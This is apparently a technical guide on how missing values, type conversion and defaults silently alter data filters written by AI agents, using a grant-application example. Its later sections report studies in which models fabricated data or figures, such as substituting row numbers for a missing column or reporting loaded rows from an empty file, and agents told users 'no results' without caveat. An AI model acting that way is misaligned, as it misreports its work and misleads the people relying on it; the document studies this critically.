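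### What recent pandas releases changed

pandas 3.0.0 and 3.1.0, both released in 2026, did not change the default. According to *What’s new in 3.0.0 (January 21, 2026)*, version 3.0.0 adds a new type for text columns but still marks missing text with NaN and follows the old rules. The release did change the optional columns that use NA. In such a column, 0/0 used to give a NaN that `isna()` did not report as missing, but now it gives NA. A negated condition that used to keep such a row will therefore drop it after the upgrade. The developers intend to separate NaN and NA again, and an experimental setting already does so.

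pandas' *What’s new in 3.1.0 (October 22, 2026)* adds a way to filter rows with an explicit choice about missing results. `df.filter(cond=mask)` drops them, `na=True` keeps them, and `na="raise"` stops the program with an error. The last option looks like the ideal safeguard for the grant filter, but it would do nothing there. The comparison with NaN has already returned a plain `False`, so the mask contains no missing result for the option to act on. It would stop the program only if the income column used NA, and pandas' *Working with missing data* still calls NA experimental and does not make it the default.

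Version 3.1.0 also changes some comparisons between a whole table and a column that uses NA. These comparisons now return NA instead of true or false. This does not affect the grant filter, because it compares one column with one number.

### Two conditions that read alike

In English, "income of at least 30,000" and "income not below 30,000" mean the same. Suppose the officer also asks for a list of applicants to refuse because their income is too high. The agent could write either of these lines, in which `~` means "not":

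```python
too_high = df[df["income"] >= 30000]
too_high = df[~(df["income"] < 30000)]
```

Comparing NaN using `>=` gives false, so the upper line leaves out the 120 applicants without a readable income. In the lower line, `<` also gives false, but `~` changes that to true, so the line includes all 120. Someone who typed "28,500" would then receive a letter saying their income is over the limit.

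Row counts don't always reveal the problem. If the agent builds the two lists with `<` and `>=`, they add up to 810 of the 930 rows, and someone may notice that 120 are missing. If it uses `<` and `~(... < ...)`, the lists add up to 930 and look complete, but the second list includes 120 people without anyone knowing whether they belong there.

Negating a comparison can instead keep records with missing values. If the agent had written the officer's rule as `(df["age"] >= 18) & ~(df["income"] >= 30000)`, the filter would have returned 570 applicants instead of 450. The extra 120 would be silent retentions, since their incomes are missing. Most programmers would treat the two versions as interchangeable, and an agent asked to tidy up the code might well replace one with the other.

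The tidyverse's *Floating point*, which documents a language for writing checks on data, warns about the same two conditions. It recommends using the positive form, `x >= y`, or also checking that the value is an ordinary finite number.

Under three-valued logic, both versions drop the record because "not unknown" is still unknown. Changing the missing-value marker can therefore change the result even if the condition stays the same. If someone converts the income column from NaN to NA, the negated version of the officer's rule matches 450 applicants instead of 570.

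### NOT IN with a NULL in the list

Three-valued logic has a trap of its own. Suppose the applications are in a database and the officer wants to exclude last year's winners:

```sql
SELECT * FROM applications
WHERE email NOT IN (SELECT email FROM winners);
```

If a single winner has no email on record, the query returns nobody at all.

For example, a list of winners might contain `ben@example.org` and a NULL, and an applicant might have the address `ana@example.org`. SQL checks whether Ana's address equals any entry, then negates the result. The comparison with Ben's address is false and the comparison with NULL is unknown, so the check gives "false or unknown", which is unknown. "Not unknown" is also unknown, so SQL drops Ana. For Ben, the check gives "true or unknown", which is true, and "not true" is false, so SQL drops him too. As long as the list contains the NULL, the negated result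 is never true, so SQL drops every applicant.

Readers usually notice an empty result, but they are less likely to when it appears only as a count in a longer report, where they might mistake "0 new applicants" for a finding.

Programmers have two common repairs, which treat applicants without an email differently. One adds `WHERE email IS NOT NULL` to the inner query, which cleans the list. An applicant whose own email is NULL still gets the answer "unknown", so in the grant data this repair would drop the 31 people who left the field blank. The other repair asks whether a matching winner exists:

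```sql
SELECT * FROM applications a
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM winners w WHERE w.email = a.email);
```

This keeps the 31 applicants, because no winner matches them. The officer may want to keep or drop them, but an agent that reports "fixed the empty result" has made that choice without saying so.

### Why dplyr added filter_out()

In dplyr, `filter()` keeps the rows that meet a condition. To remove those rows instead, people had to negate the condition with `!`, which means "not" in R. Version 1.2.0 added `filter_out()`, which removes them directly. Vaughan explains the reason in *dplyr 1.2.0* with the example of an analyst who has data on seven patients and wants to remove those who died before 2012.

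| Patient | Deceased | Year | "Deceased and before 2012" | `filter(!(...))` | `filter_out(...)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | No | 2005 | False | Kept | Kept |
| Mark | Yes | 2010 | True | Dropped | Dropped |
| Sarah | NA | NA | Unknown | Dropped | Kept |
| Davis | Yes | 2020 | False | Kept | Kept |
| Max | NA | 2010 | Unknown | Dropped | Kept |
| Derek | No | NA | False | Kept | Kept |
| Tina | Yes | NA | Unknown | Dropped | Kept |

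Only Mark is known to meet the description, but the negated `filter()` drops four patients. Derek stays despite the missing year, because he is alive and so did not die before 2012. To remove only Mark with `filter()`, the analyst has to add a test for missing values to both parts of the condition, and Vaughan calls the resulting code "horrible".

Vaughan describes removal with `filter()` as hard to teach, easy to get wrong and difficult to understand later. The developers formed this view after looking at many examples and discussing a public proposal with users. The new function is good evidence that experts consider the old pattern error-prone. However, the developers did not measure how often people make the mistake, so the function's introduction doesn't show how many records have been lost. They left `filter()` unchanged, so existing code behaves as before.

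Polars has a similar function, `remove()`, which also keeps rows whose condition is unknown. Vaughan based the design on Stata, which has long had both `keep if` and `drop if`. But Stata would give a different answer for these patients. It treats any nonzero value in a logical condition as true, including a missing one, so `drop if deceased & date < 2012` would remove Max as well as Mark.

The choice between the two functions now decides what happens to missing values. In the grant data, `filter(income < 30000)` would drop the 120 applicants with missing incomes, and `filter_out(income >= 30000)` would keep them. Automatic checks are not much help with this choice. *dplyr_filter_out*, a rule for an R code checker, suggests the new function only where the code already tests for missing values with `is.na()`. It does not flag a plain `filter(!condition)`, even though whoever wrote it may never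 have considered missing values.

### Should a filter drop unknowns by default?

Vaughan defends the default for ordinary selection, arguing that if the analyst does not know that a row should stay, it probably shouldn't. This is sensible for many rules. For example, a list of patients who may safely receive a drug should not include someone whose allergy record is blank. Dropping unknowns also means that every record in the output is known to meet the condition, so there are no missing values in that column to affect later calculations.

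Pandas tried the other obvious default, stopping with an error, when version 1.0.0 introduced true/false columns that can hold NA. According to pandas' *Nullable Boolean Data Type*, a filter containing NA would fail until users filled the gaps with true or false. By version 1.0.2, pandas treated NA as false. Presumably the error was too much of a nuisance, since real data nearly always has gaps.

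The main argument against dropping unknowns is that it counts a lack of information against the record, and the output doesn't show this. People often leave a field blank for a reason related to the answer. In a grant programme for people on low incomes, some of the 50 who left their income blank may have none to declare, so the filter would drop people the programme is meant to help. The other 70 did state their income, but the code failed to read it.

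The default also works only for listing eligible applicants, not for listing refusals. If unknown records don't belong on the first list, they don't belong on the second either, but an officer who refuses everyone outside the 450 refuses those applicants too.

Whether it is worse to wrongly keep a record or wrongly drop one depends on what the list is for. Paying a grant to someone who doesn't qualify wastes money that the officer may be able to recover, while a wrongly refused applicant might never find out why. A library's designers can't know how every dataset will be used, so they have to pick one behaviour for all of them. Dropping records with missing values is a defensible choice for selection, but it would do far less harm if the tool also reported how many it dropped for that reason. Stata prints how many records a `keep` or `drop` command deleted, but not how many of them had a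 missing value.

### Write the choice as its own condition

A reviewer can ask the agent to handle missing values on a separate line instead of inside the comparison. That line can drop the records that have them, keep those records, or set them aside for someone to look at.

```python
adult = df["age"] >= 18
low = df["income"] < 30000
unknown = df["income"].isna()

drop_unknown = df[adult & low & ~unknown]     # 450 applicants
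keep_unknown = df[adult & (low | unknown)]    # 570 applicants
set_aside = df[adult & unknown]               # 120 applicants
```

In pandas, `& ~unknown` doesn't change the result, because `low` is already false for NaN. But it shows readers that somebody decided to exclude missing values, and the condition still gives 450 if the column later changes to NA or someone translates the code for SAS. In Polars, the test for null does not find NaN, so the code has to check for both.

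Dropping records with unknown income is reasonable if the summary reports it, because the loss then follows a stated rule. If the filter keeps them, it should add a column that marks their income as unknown, or the next person to use the file will assume that all 570 qualified.

For the grant file, setting the records aside is the best of the three options, because someone can still find out the answer. If the agent saved the original text before converting it, anyone who opens the list of 120 will see that 70 incomes need only the comma removed. The officer can write to the other 50.

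## Check what type conversion did before the comparison

The grant filter drops 120 applicants for a missing income, but 70 of them had stated an income that a person could read. The code lost those 70 incomes when it converted the column from text to numbers.

A 42-year-old applicant might type their income as "28,500". Python's `csv` module returns every field as text, and the loop changes only the date and the age, so the income reaches pandas as text. The function `to_numeric` doesn't accept the comma and returns NaN, so the filter drops the applicant even though their income was low enough.

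The same line of code also overwrites the original column with the converted one. After that, you have to go back to the file to tell the 70 applicants who typed a comma from the 50 who left the field blank.

Removing the commas first, with `df["income"].str.replace(",", "")`, would let all 70 incomes convert to numbers. The filter would then return between 450 and 520 applicants, depending on how many of those incomes are below 30,000.

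An agent may add `errors="coerce"` just to get past an error. Suppose it loaded the file with `read_csv`, which guesses a type for each column. By default, pandas recognises no thousands separator, so a single "28,500" keeps the whole income column as text, and comparing text with 30000 raises an error that stops the program. The agent could clear that error with `errors="coerce"` or by reading the file with `thousands=","`, but only the second option keeps the 70 incomes.

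### Requested and automatic conversion

The call to `to_numeric` is an explicit conversion, so a reviewer can find it by searching the code. Microsoft's SQL Server database has a similar function, `TRY_CAST`. According to Microsoft, it returns NULL when a conversion fails, so a later condition drops the record in the same way.

Automatic conversion is harder to find because the code contains no instruction for it. The tool converts a value because the two sides of a comparison have different types, or because it guesses types while reading a file.

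According to the MySQL manual, MySQL compares text with a number by converting both to floating-point numbers, the usual format for fractions. It uses the digits at the start of the text and ignores the rest, so `'6x'` becomes 6 and `'x6'` becomes 0. JavaScript, the language of web pages, does not ignore stray letters or commas. MDN's web reference page *Less than or equal (<=)* explains that text that is not a number becomes NaN, while empty text becomes 0.

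If the grant filter left the incomes as text and compared them with the number 30000 in these tools, the results would differ widely:

| Income as typed | pandas with `errors="coerce"` | MySQL | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| `28,500` | NaN, dropped | 28, kept | NaN, dropped |
| `41,000` | NaN, dropped | 41, kept | NaN, dropped |
| Blank | NaN, dropped | 0, kept | 0, kept |
| Applicants in the result | 450 | 570 | 500 |

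MySQL would keep the applicant with 28,500 for the wrong reason and the one with 41,000 by mistake. It raises a warning for each text value it cuts short, but the program running the query has to retrieve the warnings separately. MySQL also has a strict mode that rejects bad values, but it does not apply to an ordinary `SELECT`. In the manual's example, searching for the number 0 in a column of fruit names returns all five fruits. In strict mode, the same search stops with an error if the statement also saves its result as a new table.

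JavaScript also converts two kinds of missing value differently. An income of `null` becomes 0 and passes the test, while a missing income field gives `undefined`, which becomes NaN and fails. Two applicants who both left the question blank could therefore get opposite results because their forms stored the blank differently.

### Values that change without going missing

The 70 incomes with commas at least leave countable gaps. Other conversions produce usable but wrong values, and a few corrupt some records this way and lose others.

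| In the file | What the code compares | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes `9500` and `120000`, compared with the text `"30000"` | Characters, from left to right | Drops the first applicant and keeps the second |
| Postal code `02139` | The number 2139 | Alters the code; a filter for `"02139"` drops the record |
| Application number `9007199254740993` | 9007199254740992 | Alters the number; the record passes or fails as another one |
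| Country code `NA`, for Namibia | A missing value | Drops the record from a list of chosen countries |
| Income `28500,50`, with a decimal comma | NaN | Drops the record |
| Income `41.000`, with a point for thousands | 41 | Alters the income and keeps the record |
| Date `03/04/2026`, meaning 3 April | 4 March | Alters the date; a deadline decides whether the record stays |

Text is compared character by character, so "9" sorts after "10" because 9 comes after 1. MySQL and Python compare two texts this way, and so does JavaScript, according to MDN's *Less than*. Numbers are compared this way only when both sides are text, for example when the agent puts quotation marks around the limit or reads it from a settings file. The effect is especially bad for a low-income grant, because the filter refuses someone with an income of 9,500 and accepts someone with 120,000.

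Postal codes lose their leading zeros because `read_csv` converts a column of digits to numbers. In pandas, a number never equals a string, and comparing them raises no error, so a filter for `"02139"` returns no rows. Reading the column with `dtype={"postcode": str}` prevents this. Identifiers that have lost their leading zeros also stop matching when the code joins two tables.

Long identifiers can change because a floating-point number holds only about 16 digits. MDN's *Number.MAX_SAFE_INTEGER* puts the limit for exact whole numbers in JavaScript at 9,007,199,254,740,991. pandas also stores a column of whole numbers as floating-point if any value is blank. Above the limit, neighbouring application numbers can become equal, so a filter meant to exclude one applicant may exclude two. By default, Excel keeps only the first 15 digits of a long number and replaces the rest with zeros, according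 to Microsoft's *Data import and analysis options in Excel*.

The Namibian applicants disappear because `read_csv` treats certain strings as missing. The pandas documentation lists "NA", "n/a", "NULL" and "None" among them. An applicant who writes "None" under income probably means zero, which is below the limit, but the filter would drop that person too. Declaring the column as text doesn't help, because pandas still reads these values as missing. The option `keep_default_na=False` turns off this default list.

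The obvious repair for the grant file is to remove every comma. This fixes "28,500", but it also turns `28500,50`, where the comma marks the decimal, into 2,850,050, and the filter then drops that applicant for having too high an income. Points used as thousands separators are worse, because `41.000` converts without an error and passes the filter as an income of 41.

### Dates with the day first

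Unless the code specifies otherwise, pandas infers a column's date format from the first value and applies it to all the others. If the first value is `03/04/2026`, pandas reads it as 4 March, with the month first. A later `14/03/2026` then does not fit, because there is no month 14. By default the program stops, but with `errors="coerce"` the date becomes missing.

Suppose a file contains one day-first date for every day of a non-leap year, and pandas reads them all as month-first. The 221 dates after the 12th of a month go missing, and 132 others turn into different dates. Only the 12 dates whose day and month are the same number, such as 5 May, are read correctly. But if the file begins with `14/03/2026`, pandas infers that the day comes first and reads every date correctly, so sorting the file can change the result.

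Older versions of pandas inferred the day and month order separately for each value. *PDEP-4* (Gorelli, 2022), the proposal that ended this in version 2.0, shows pandas reading `12-01-2000` as 1 December and `13-01-2000` as 13 January, with no error or warning. The old behaviour is still available as `format="mixed"`, which is described as risky in the documentation.

With that option, every date would parse and all 1,000 rows would survive the loop, including the 40 applicants whom the grant filter loses over their dates. However, if the programme had a deadline of 31 March, an application sent on 3 April would be read as 4 March and pass. It is safer to write out the second format, `%d/%m/%Y`, once somebody has confirmed that these applicants put the day first.

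In SQL Server, the order in which a date's day and month are read can depend on a setting outside the query. In Microsoft's example, `TRY_CAST` converts `12/31/2022` to a date when `DATEFORMAT` is month-first and returns NULL when it is day-first. The same query on the same data can therefore keep a record on one connection and drop it on another.

### Gene names that became dates

The best measurements of automatic conversion come from biology. Researchers often publish lists of genes as Excel files, and Excel by default turned gene names such as SEPT2 and MARCH1 into the dates 2 September and 1 March. Biologists first described the problem in 2004.

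Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, searched the Excel files attached to papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015 for gene names changed by type conversion. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had at least one. The 987 affected files contained 23,861 converted names. In 166 of these files, nothing else identified the genes, so a reader could not work out the original names.

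Five years later, *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) found errors in 30.9% of papers with gene lists (3,436 of 11,117) published from 2014 to 2020. The rate stayed between 28% and 33% in every year, so this doesn't mean that the problem had grown. The second study covered many more journals and also detected names that had turned into five-digit numbers, which is how a spreadsheet stores dates. Such numbers accounted for about 16% of the affected files that the researchers examined by type. Without them the rate would still be roughly 26%, so most of the difference probably comes from the wider choice of journals.

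The first study received a lot of attention in 2016, but the rate did not fall afterwards. The committee that names human genes eventually renamed the affected genes to avoid the conversion, so SEPT1 is now SEPTIN1, but the old names are still in use. *Gene Updater*, which presents a repair tool, reports date errors in 28 of 81 files from June 2022 that contained gene symbols. The tool could not repair `Mar-01` in files without other information about the gene, because spreadsheets convert both MARC1 and MARCH1 to that date.

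These rates are the share of papers with at least one error, and two dozen wrong names in a list of thousands may not affect a paper's conclusions. But anyone who filters such a list for SEPT2 will get no rows and may conclude that the gene was never in the list.

Defaults also change between versions. Ziemann and colleagues found that Google Sheets left gene names unchanged and LibreOffice converted them, while Abeysooriya and colleagues found the reverse. In *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*, Fifadra (2023) announced settings that let all Excel users turn the conversions off. These settings do not work while a macro (a small program inside the spreadsheet) is running, and several users commented on the announcement that Excel still converted their files.

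Abeysooriya and colleagues recommend using Python or R instead, because they don't turn gene names into dates. This is sound advice for genes, but scripts make other conversions, as the Namibia example shows. A script also can't recover data lost before it runs. If the grants officer opens the applications in Excel and saves them before giving them to the agent, any zeros or digits Excel dropped will be missing from the input, and reading the agent's code won't reveal the loss.

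### What the RADAR benchmark found in 2025

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested how well language models notice faulty values. Their test, the RADAR benchmark, has 53 questions about clean tables, such as the average fare per mile of a set of taxi rides. For each question, data experts wrote short programs that plant one kind of fault in at most 10% of the rows. The faults are:

- blank cells
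- bad values, such as -1, 9999 or TEST
- implausible extremes
- inconsistent formatting, such as "22 lbs" beside "22 pounds"
- contradictions, such as a ride that ends before it starts

Each program also produces a repaired table, which supplies the correct answer. The experts placed the faults so that calculating without handling them gives a wrong answer or none. The scores below are the percentages of correct answers when the models could write and run Python code.

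| Model | Clean | Blank | Bad value | Extreme | Formatting | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.5 | 20.8 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 15.1 | 14.3 |

OpenAI's o4-mini did best on clean tables, where it answered every question correctly. When cells were blank, it got only about half right, even though the prompt told the models to watch for all five kinds of fault. The grants officer's request contains no such warning.

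When the models could use code, they sometimes applied a general routine, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong. Dropping such rows is often the right answer in this test. o4-mini solved 67.6% of the tasks that required dropping rows, but only 44.8% of those that required recovering a value from other cells. The gap was wider for DeepSeek-R1, at 66.7% against 31.4%. These figures exclude formatting faults, which are the most similar to the 70 commas and which most of the models handled comparatively well.

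These scores are out of date, since current models are far more capable. The newer Gemma 4 31B, for example, did very well in the survey comparison described earlier, although the tasks were different. The RADAR benchmark also graded only the final answer, so a model that dropped the right rows without telling the user scored as well as one that reported dropping them.

### Count the failures, list them, then decide

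A reviewer can check a requested conversion with a few lines, placed just before the code overwrites the column:

```python
text = df["income"].str.strip()
blank = text == ""
number = pd.to_numeric(text, errors="coerce")
failed = number.isna() & ~blank

blank.sum(), number.isna().sum(), failed.sum()    # 50, 120, 70
text[failed].value_counts()
```

The count of missing values rises from 50 to 120, so the conversion lost 70 values. The first count should include blanks, because the `csv` module returns them as empty text, which `isna()` does not report. With `isna()` alone, the count would rise from 0 to 120, and the conversion would appear to have lost all 120 values.

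The last line lists each distinct value that failed and how often it occurs. In the grant file, even someone who doesn't program would see that the problem is a comma. If a large file has thousands of distinct values, it helps to replace every digit with a 9 before counting, so that "28,500" and "41,000" both appear as `99,999`.

What to do next depends on the values in the list. If a value has only one sensible reading, the code can repair it. If a person could find out the answer, as with the 50 blanks, the code should set the record aside. If nobody has looked at that kind of value before, the program should stop. The following lines do all three:

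```python
grouped = text.str.fullmatch(r"\d{1,3}(,\d{3})+")
text = text.mask(grouped, text.str.replace(",", ""))

df["income_text"] = df["income"]
df["income"] = pd.to_numeric(text.mask(blank))
to_ask = df[df["income"].isna()]                  # 50 applicants
```

The pattern in the first line accepts a comma only when groups of exactly three digits follow it, so `28,500` becomes `28500` but `28500,50` stays as it is. The conversion no longer has `errors="coerce"`, so the program stops at `28500,50` or any other value it cannot convert. The original text remains in its own column. For an unattended overnight job, it may be better to add the records that fail conversion to the list of people to ask than to stop the program.

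This procedure finds values that failed to convert, but not values that changed. For numbers, the reviewer can convert the result back to text and list the rows where it differs from the original, ignoring a final ".0". This check finds lost zeros, rounded identifiers and the income of `41.000`.

The same check doesn't work for swapped dates, because `03/04/2026` looks identical when the program writes it out again with the month first. If pandas has read a column of day-first dates as month-first and discarded the failures, no remaining date falls after the 12th. With `format="mixed"`, dates after the 12th survive and this sign is missing, so the reviewer has to compare a few of the dates on or before the 12th with another record of when the applications arrived, such as the confirmation emails.

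## Find the defaults that stand in for absent values

Counting missing values before the last line of the grant filter would reveal the 120 unreadable incomes, but not the 25 blank ages. The expression `int(row["age"] or 0)` turns each blank into 0 inside the loop, before the table exists, so `df["age"].isna().sum()` returns 0.

The filter then applies the officer's rule correctly, but to ages that nobody supplied. Suppose the agent sets aside the 120 applicants with unreadable incomes, and the officer asks how many of the other 810 failed the rule. Since 450 passed, the code would count 360 failures, but only 335 of these applicants are known to be under 18 or to earn too much. The other 25 have low enough incomes but no recorded age, and any adults among them should have passed.

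A reviewer can still find the records with a default age in this file. No grant applicant is 0 years old, so the 25 records counted by `(df["age"] == 0).sum()` must be defaults. In a file of hospital visits, the same default would mix patients of unknown age with newborns, and the age column could not be used to separate them.

### What each form counts as absent

Programmers write defaults in several ways, and each way replaces different values. In this table, `d` is the substitute.

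| Code | Field not in the record | None or NULL | Empty text | NaN | Genuine 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `row.get("income", d)` | Replaced | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| `row.get("income") or d` | Replaced | Replaced | Replaced | Unchanged | Replaced |
| pandas `df["income"].fillna(d)` | Error | Replaced | Unchanged | Replaced | Unchanged |
| SQL `COALESCE(income, d)` | Error | Replaced | Unchanged in most databases | Unchanged | Unchanged |

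The first form looks up a field in a Python dictionary and uses the fallback only if the field itself is absent. It would not have replaced the blank ages, because the `csv` module reads those as empty text. It is most dangerous when the code has the wrong field name. If the agent wrote `row.get("Income", 0)` for a column headed `income`, every applicant would have an income of 0, and the filter would keep every adult regardless of earnings. With `row["Income"]`, the same mistake raises an error.

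In Python, `or` replaces any value treated as false, including a real zero. Suppose the incomes were already numbers and the agent wrote `income or 35000`, assuming that people who left the field blank earn a typical 35,000. An applicant who truthfully entered 0 would then count as earning 35,000, so the filter would refuse the poorest applicants. JavaScript's `||` has the same flaw, while the newer `??` replaces only `null` and `undefined`.

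`COALESCE` returns its first non-NULL argument, so `COALESCE(income, 0) < 30000` is true for everyone without an income. A database can also supply a default when it stores a record. If the income column has `DEFAULT 0`, the database stores 0 for a record that arrives without an income. Later queries don't show this substitution, so the reviewer has to read the table's definition to find it.

Function parameters can have defaults too. If `load_applications()` is defined with `include_late=False`, calling it with no arguments leaves out late applications, and nothing in the call shows this.

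### The same zero can keep people

Filling the 50 blank incomes with 0 would have the opposite effect. All 50 applicants are adults, so the filter would keep them all and return 500 people instead of 450.

If `fillna(0)` ran after the conversion to numbers, the 70 incomes with commas would already be NaN too. All 120 NaN values would become 0, and the filter would return 570 applicants, including the one who typed "41,000", who would be listed as having no income.

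Filling in the missing incomes with the average of the known ones gives all 120 applicants the same income, so they all pass or all fail. The filter keeps them all if that average is 29,000 and drops them all if it is 31,000. A few well-paid applicants could raise the average above the limit, and the filter would then drop all 120.

### Placeholder numbers in the file

Sometimes the substitute is already in the data. Many older systems have no marker for a missing number and store a value such as -999 or 9999 instead. A reviewer then won't find a default in the code that reads the file.

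If the grants system had stored the 50 blank incomes as -999, the filter would have kept all 50, because -999 is below 30,000. A code of 99999 would have excluded them. Both codes would pass the conversion checks because they are valid numbers. The "bad values" that Gu and colleagues planted in the RADAR benchmark include such codes and `#REF!`, which a spreadsheet shows when a formula refers to a cell that no longer exists.

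Placeholders tend to be extreme and to repeat, so two quick checks find most of them:

```python
df["income"].describe()               # look at min and max
df["income"].value_counts().head(10)  # look for an odd value that repeats
```

Once somebody has confirmed that -999 means a missing income, `read_csv` can convert it to a missing value with `na_values={"income": [-999]}`. The setting names the column because -999 may be a real value in another one, such as an account balance. Dates have placeholders too. Many systems count time from 1 January 1970, so a cluster of records with that date usually means that a program read a stored 0 as a date.

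### Defaults on the other side of a data request

Code that fetches records from an online service also depends on the service's defaults. Most services split long results into pages and choose a page size if the request doesn't give one. If the grants system sent 100 applications per page, a program that made only one request would filter those 100 and never receive the other 900. An agent can cause the same loss by leaving in a `LIMIT 100` that it added for a quick look at the data. Comparing the number of rows received with the service's total reveals both errors.

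A service must also handle search conditions that it does not recognise. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows one commercial people-search service doing this badly in two ways. A search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people with the service's own code, `vp`, and the range written as `51,200`. Replacing `vp` with `vice_president` returned nobody. Writing the range as `51-200` returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size condition, so the service had evidently ignored the condition. All the requests returned a success status.

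The researchers then sent 219 slightly altered requests to services from 27 vendors, for example replacing a term with a synonym or changing a number's format. They excluded the cases where the service understood the altered value. When only a written description gave the allowed values, 44 of 61 altered requests failed silently. When the service published the allowed values in a form that a program can check, all 111 altered requests produced an error.

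The contrast comes partly from the method. All requests went through Monid, an intermediary that checks them against the published rules, and Monid raised 110 of the 111 errors. The researchers are also affiliated with Monid. Still, the 44 silent failures happened at the vendors, after the requests had passed Monid's check.

To see what agents would tell users, Li and colleagues asked twelve models ordinary questions, such as how many people work in engineering at American companies. The service used a fixed list of department names, and its description gave only one example from the list. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended with zero rows, although the true answers were in the millions. In 41% of those 94, the agent told the user that there were no such people, and in 28% it did so without any caveat. In another 12% of answers, the agent supplied its own figure, such as five to seven million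 engineers. Most answers included a caveat, but a user who reads "this may reflect the database's limits" cannot find out whether it does.

Eleven of the 94 runs tried a different search term before answering, and none recovered the missing people. In one trace, a model searched for "engineering" twice and then dropped the department condition. The service returned 42,619,384 rows, a believable number for a question about American workers, but the rows included people in every department. When a search returns nothing, Li and colleagues recommend repeating it without the condition to learn whether the condition caused the empty result. The code then has to keep the second result separate, or it will silently keep everyone the condition should have removed.

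The researchers chose this trap because it works, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents meet one. Two other vendors produced no empty results in 355 calls. But with one of them, models asked for certified pre-owned cars searched for "used" cars in all 23 attempts, because the description listed only "used or new". The search returned 21 plausible rows of the wrong kind, which is harder to notice than an empty result. For the department field, publishing the full list of allowed values in checkable form reduced failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

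### When the agent invents the missing data

A default can also replace a whole column. Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds credit-risk models, described a small test of this in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2026. A short Python program read a table and added 1 to a column called `index_value`. The table had no such column, so no code could repair the fault. Twiss sent the error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, mostly variants of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and asked each one ten times for corrected code without commentary.

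GPT-4 gave a useful answer in all ten trials, for example by adding a clear error for the missing column. GPT-4.1 printed the list of existing columns in nine of its ten trials. GPT-5 substituted row numbers for the missing column in every trial, so the program ran but filled the new column with numbers unrelated to the intended ones. Twiss reported a similar change from older to newer Claude models.

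The test covers one fault, and Twiss alone judged the answers. The instruction to leave out commentary removed the easiest way to report a missing column. The name `index_value` was also ambiguous, since pandas calls its row labels the index, and a programmer might also have guessed that the name referred to them. A column called `income` would have been a fairer test. All of the models tested are well behind the current ones.

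*TrustDABench* (2026) has a case without that ambiguity. It deleted the "Total Score" column, with its 619 values, from a workbook of staff evaluations and asked for the average total score. Gemini 3 Pro searched the sheets and found that the column was missing, then made up a total on a scale that seemed plausible. The workbook still contained four partial scores, but no rule for combining them.

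*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tests AI systems that carry out research. In all three scenarios where the source file was empty, every model generated synthetic data. In one of them, the file had nine column headings and no rows. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows and gave average vibration and temperature readings without disclosing that it had generated the data.

The figure is much lower for a system in ordinary use. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examined 1,275 replies that a deployed travel agent gave when it had search results to work from. Only five contained invented tables, with placeholder flights such as UA123. In all five, the table the user had asked about never reached the model because a search had failed to run. The figures are compatible because the research tests removed the data every time, whereas the travel agent usually had them. A reviewer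 should therefore first check that every column and file the code uses exists in the input.

### When a default is legitimate

A default is sound when a missing value has a known meaning. If a complete list of past grants has no entry for an applicant, that applicant has received no grants, so 0 is the correct value. A blank age doesn't imply any particular age. The person who runs the data usually knows what a missing value means, but the agent usually doesn't, so the request should include that information.

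*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* shows how much stating a default can help. Some questions were about the orders of a company that was not in the database, and the correct answer was 0. DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes substituted a company with a similar name, or dropped the company condition and counted every company's orders. With an instruction to assume 0 for an absent company, its success rate rose from 52.9% to 87.5%, averaged over eight runs. Some of the gain came from a second instruction, to inspect the table structure first. But the remaining failures mostly involved absent status values, for which the instructions gave no default.

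If the code does fill a value, the column that marks it has to come first:

```python
df["income_filled"] = df["income"].isna()
df["income"] = df["income"].fillna(0)
result = df[(df["age"] >= 18) & (df["income"] < 30000)]
result["income_filled"].sum()    # 120 of 570
```

Missing incomes need to be marked before `fillna` runs, because afterwards they look the same as real zeros. The summary can then report "570 applicants, including 120 with unknown income counted as 0". The ages only need to be left unfilled. `int(row["age"]) if row["age"] else None` keeps the 25 blanks missing, so `isna()` can count them.

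The choice of substitute matters even when records are analyzed only in aggregate. *DAAF* (2026) describes a detector of failed agent runs that combines several signals, some of which may be unavailable. On one set of runs, the detector ranked a failed run above a successful one 74% of the time when unavailable signals were marked as such, but only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance, when they were replaced with zeros. Filling in the average worked exactly as well as the marker, so the harm came from using zeros, not from filling in values. But an average still hides which values are real, and a filter with a fixed limit needs that information.

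A marker also helps only if the later code uses it. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 154 questions based on the RADAR benchmark. In one version of each table, the researchers marked every faulty cell that could affect the answer and told the model to correct the value or leave out the row. Accuracy was about the same as with the unmarked table, even when the models could run code. When the researchers made the corrections themselves, accuracy was 39 to 59 percentage points higher than with the marks. So if another agent will work on the filtered file, setting the 120 applicants aside is safer than relying on `income_filled`.

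## Check deduplication, grouping and joins

The grants officer did not mention duplicates in the request, but `df.drop_duplicates(subset="email")` removes 30 of the 31 applicants with a blank email. The other 929 applicants who reach this line all gave different addresses, so the line removes no real duplicates.

Removing duplicates requires deciding which fields must match for two records to count as the same and which copy to keep. If the code specifies neither, pandas compares all columns and keeps the first copy. Here the agent specified the email field but not which copy to keep, so pandas kept the first of the 31 records. With `keep="last"` it would have kept the last, and with `keep=False` it would have removed all 31.

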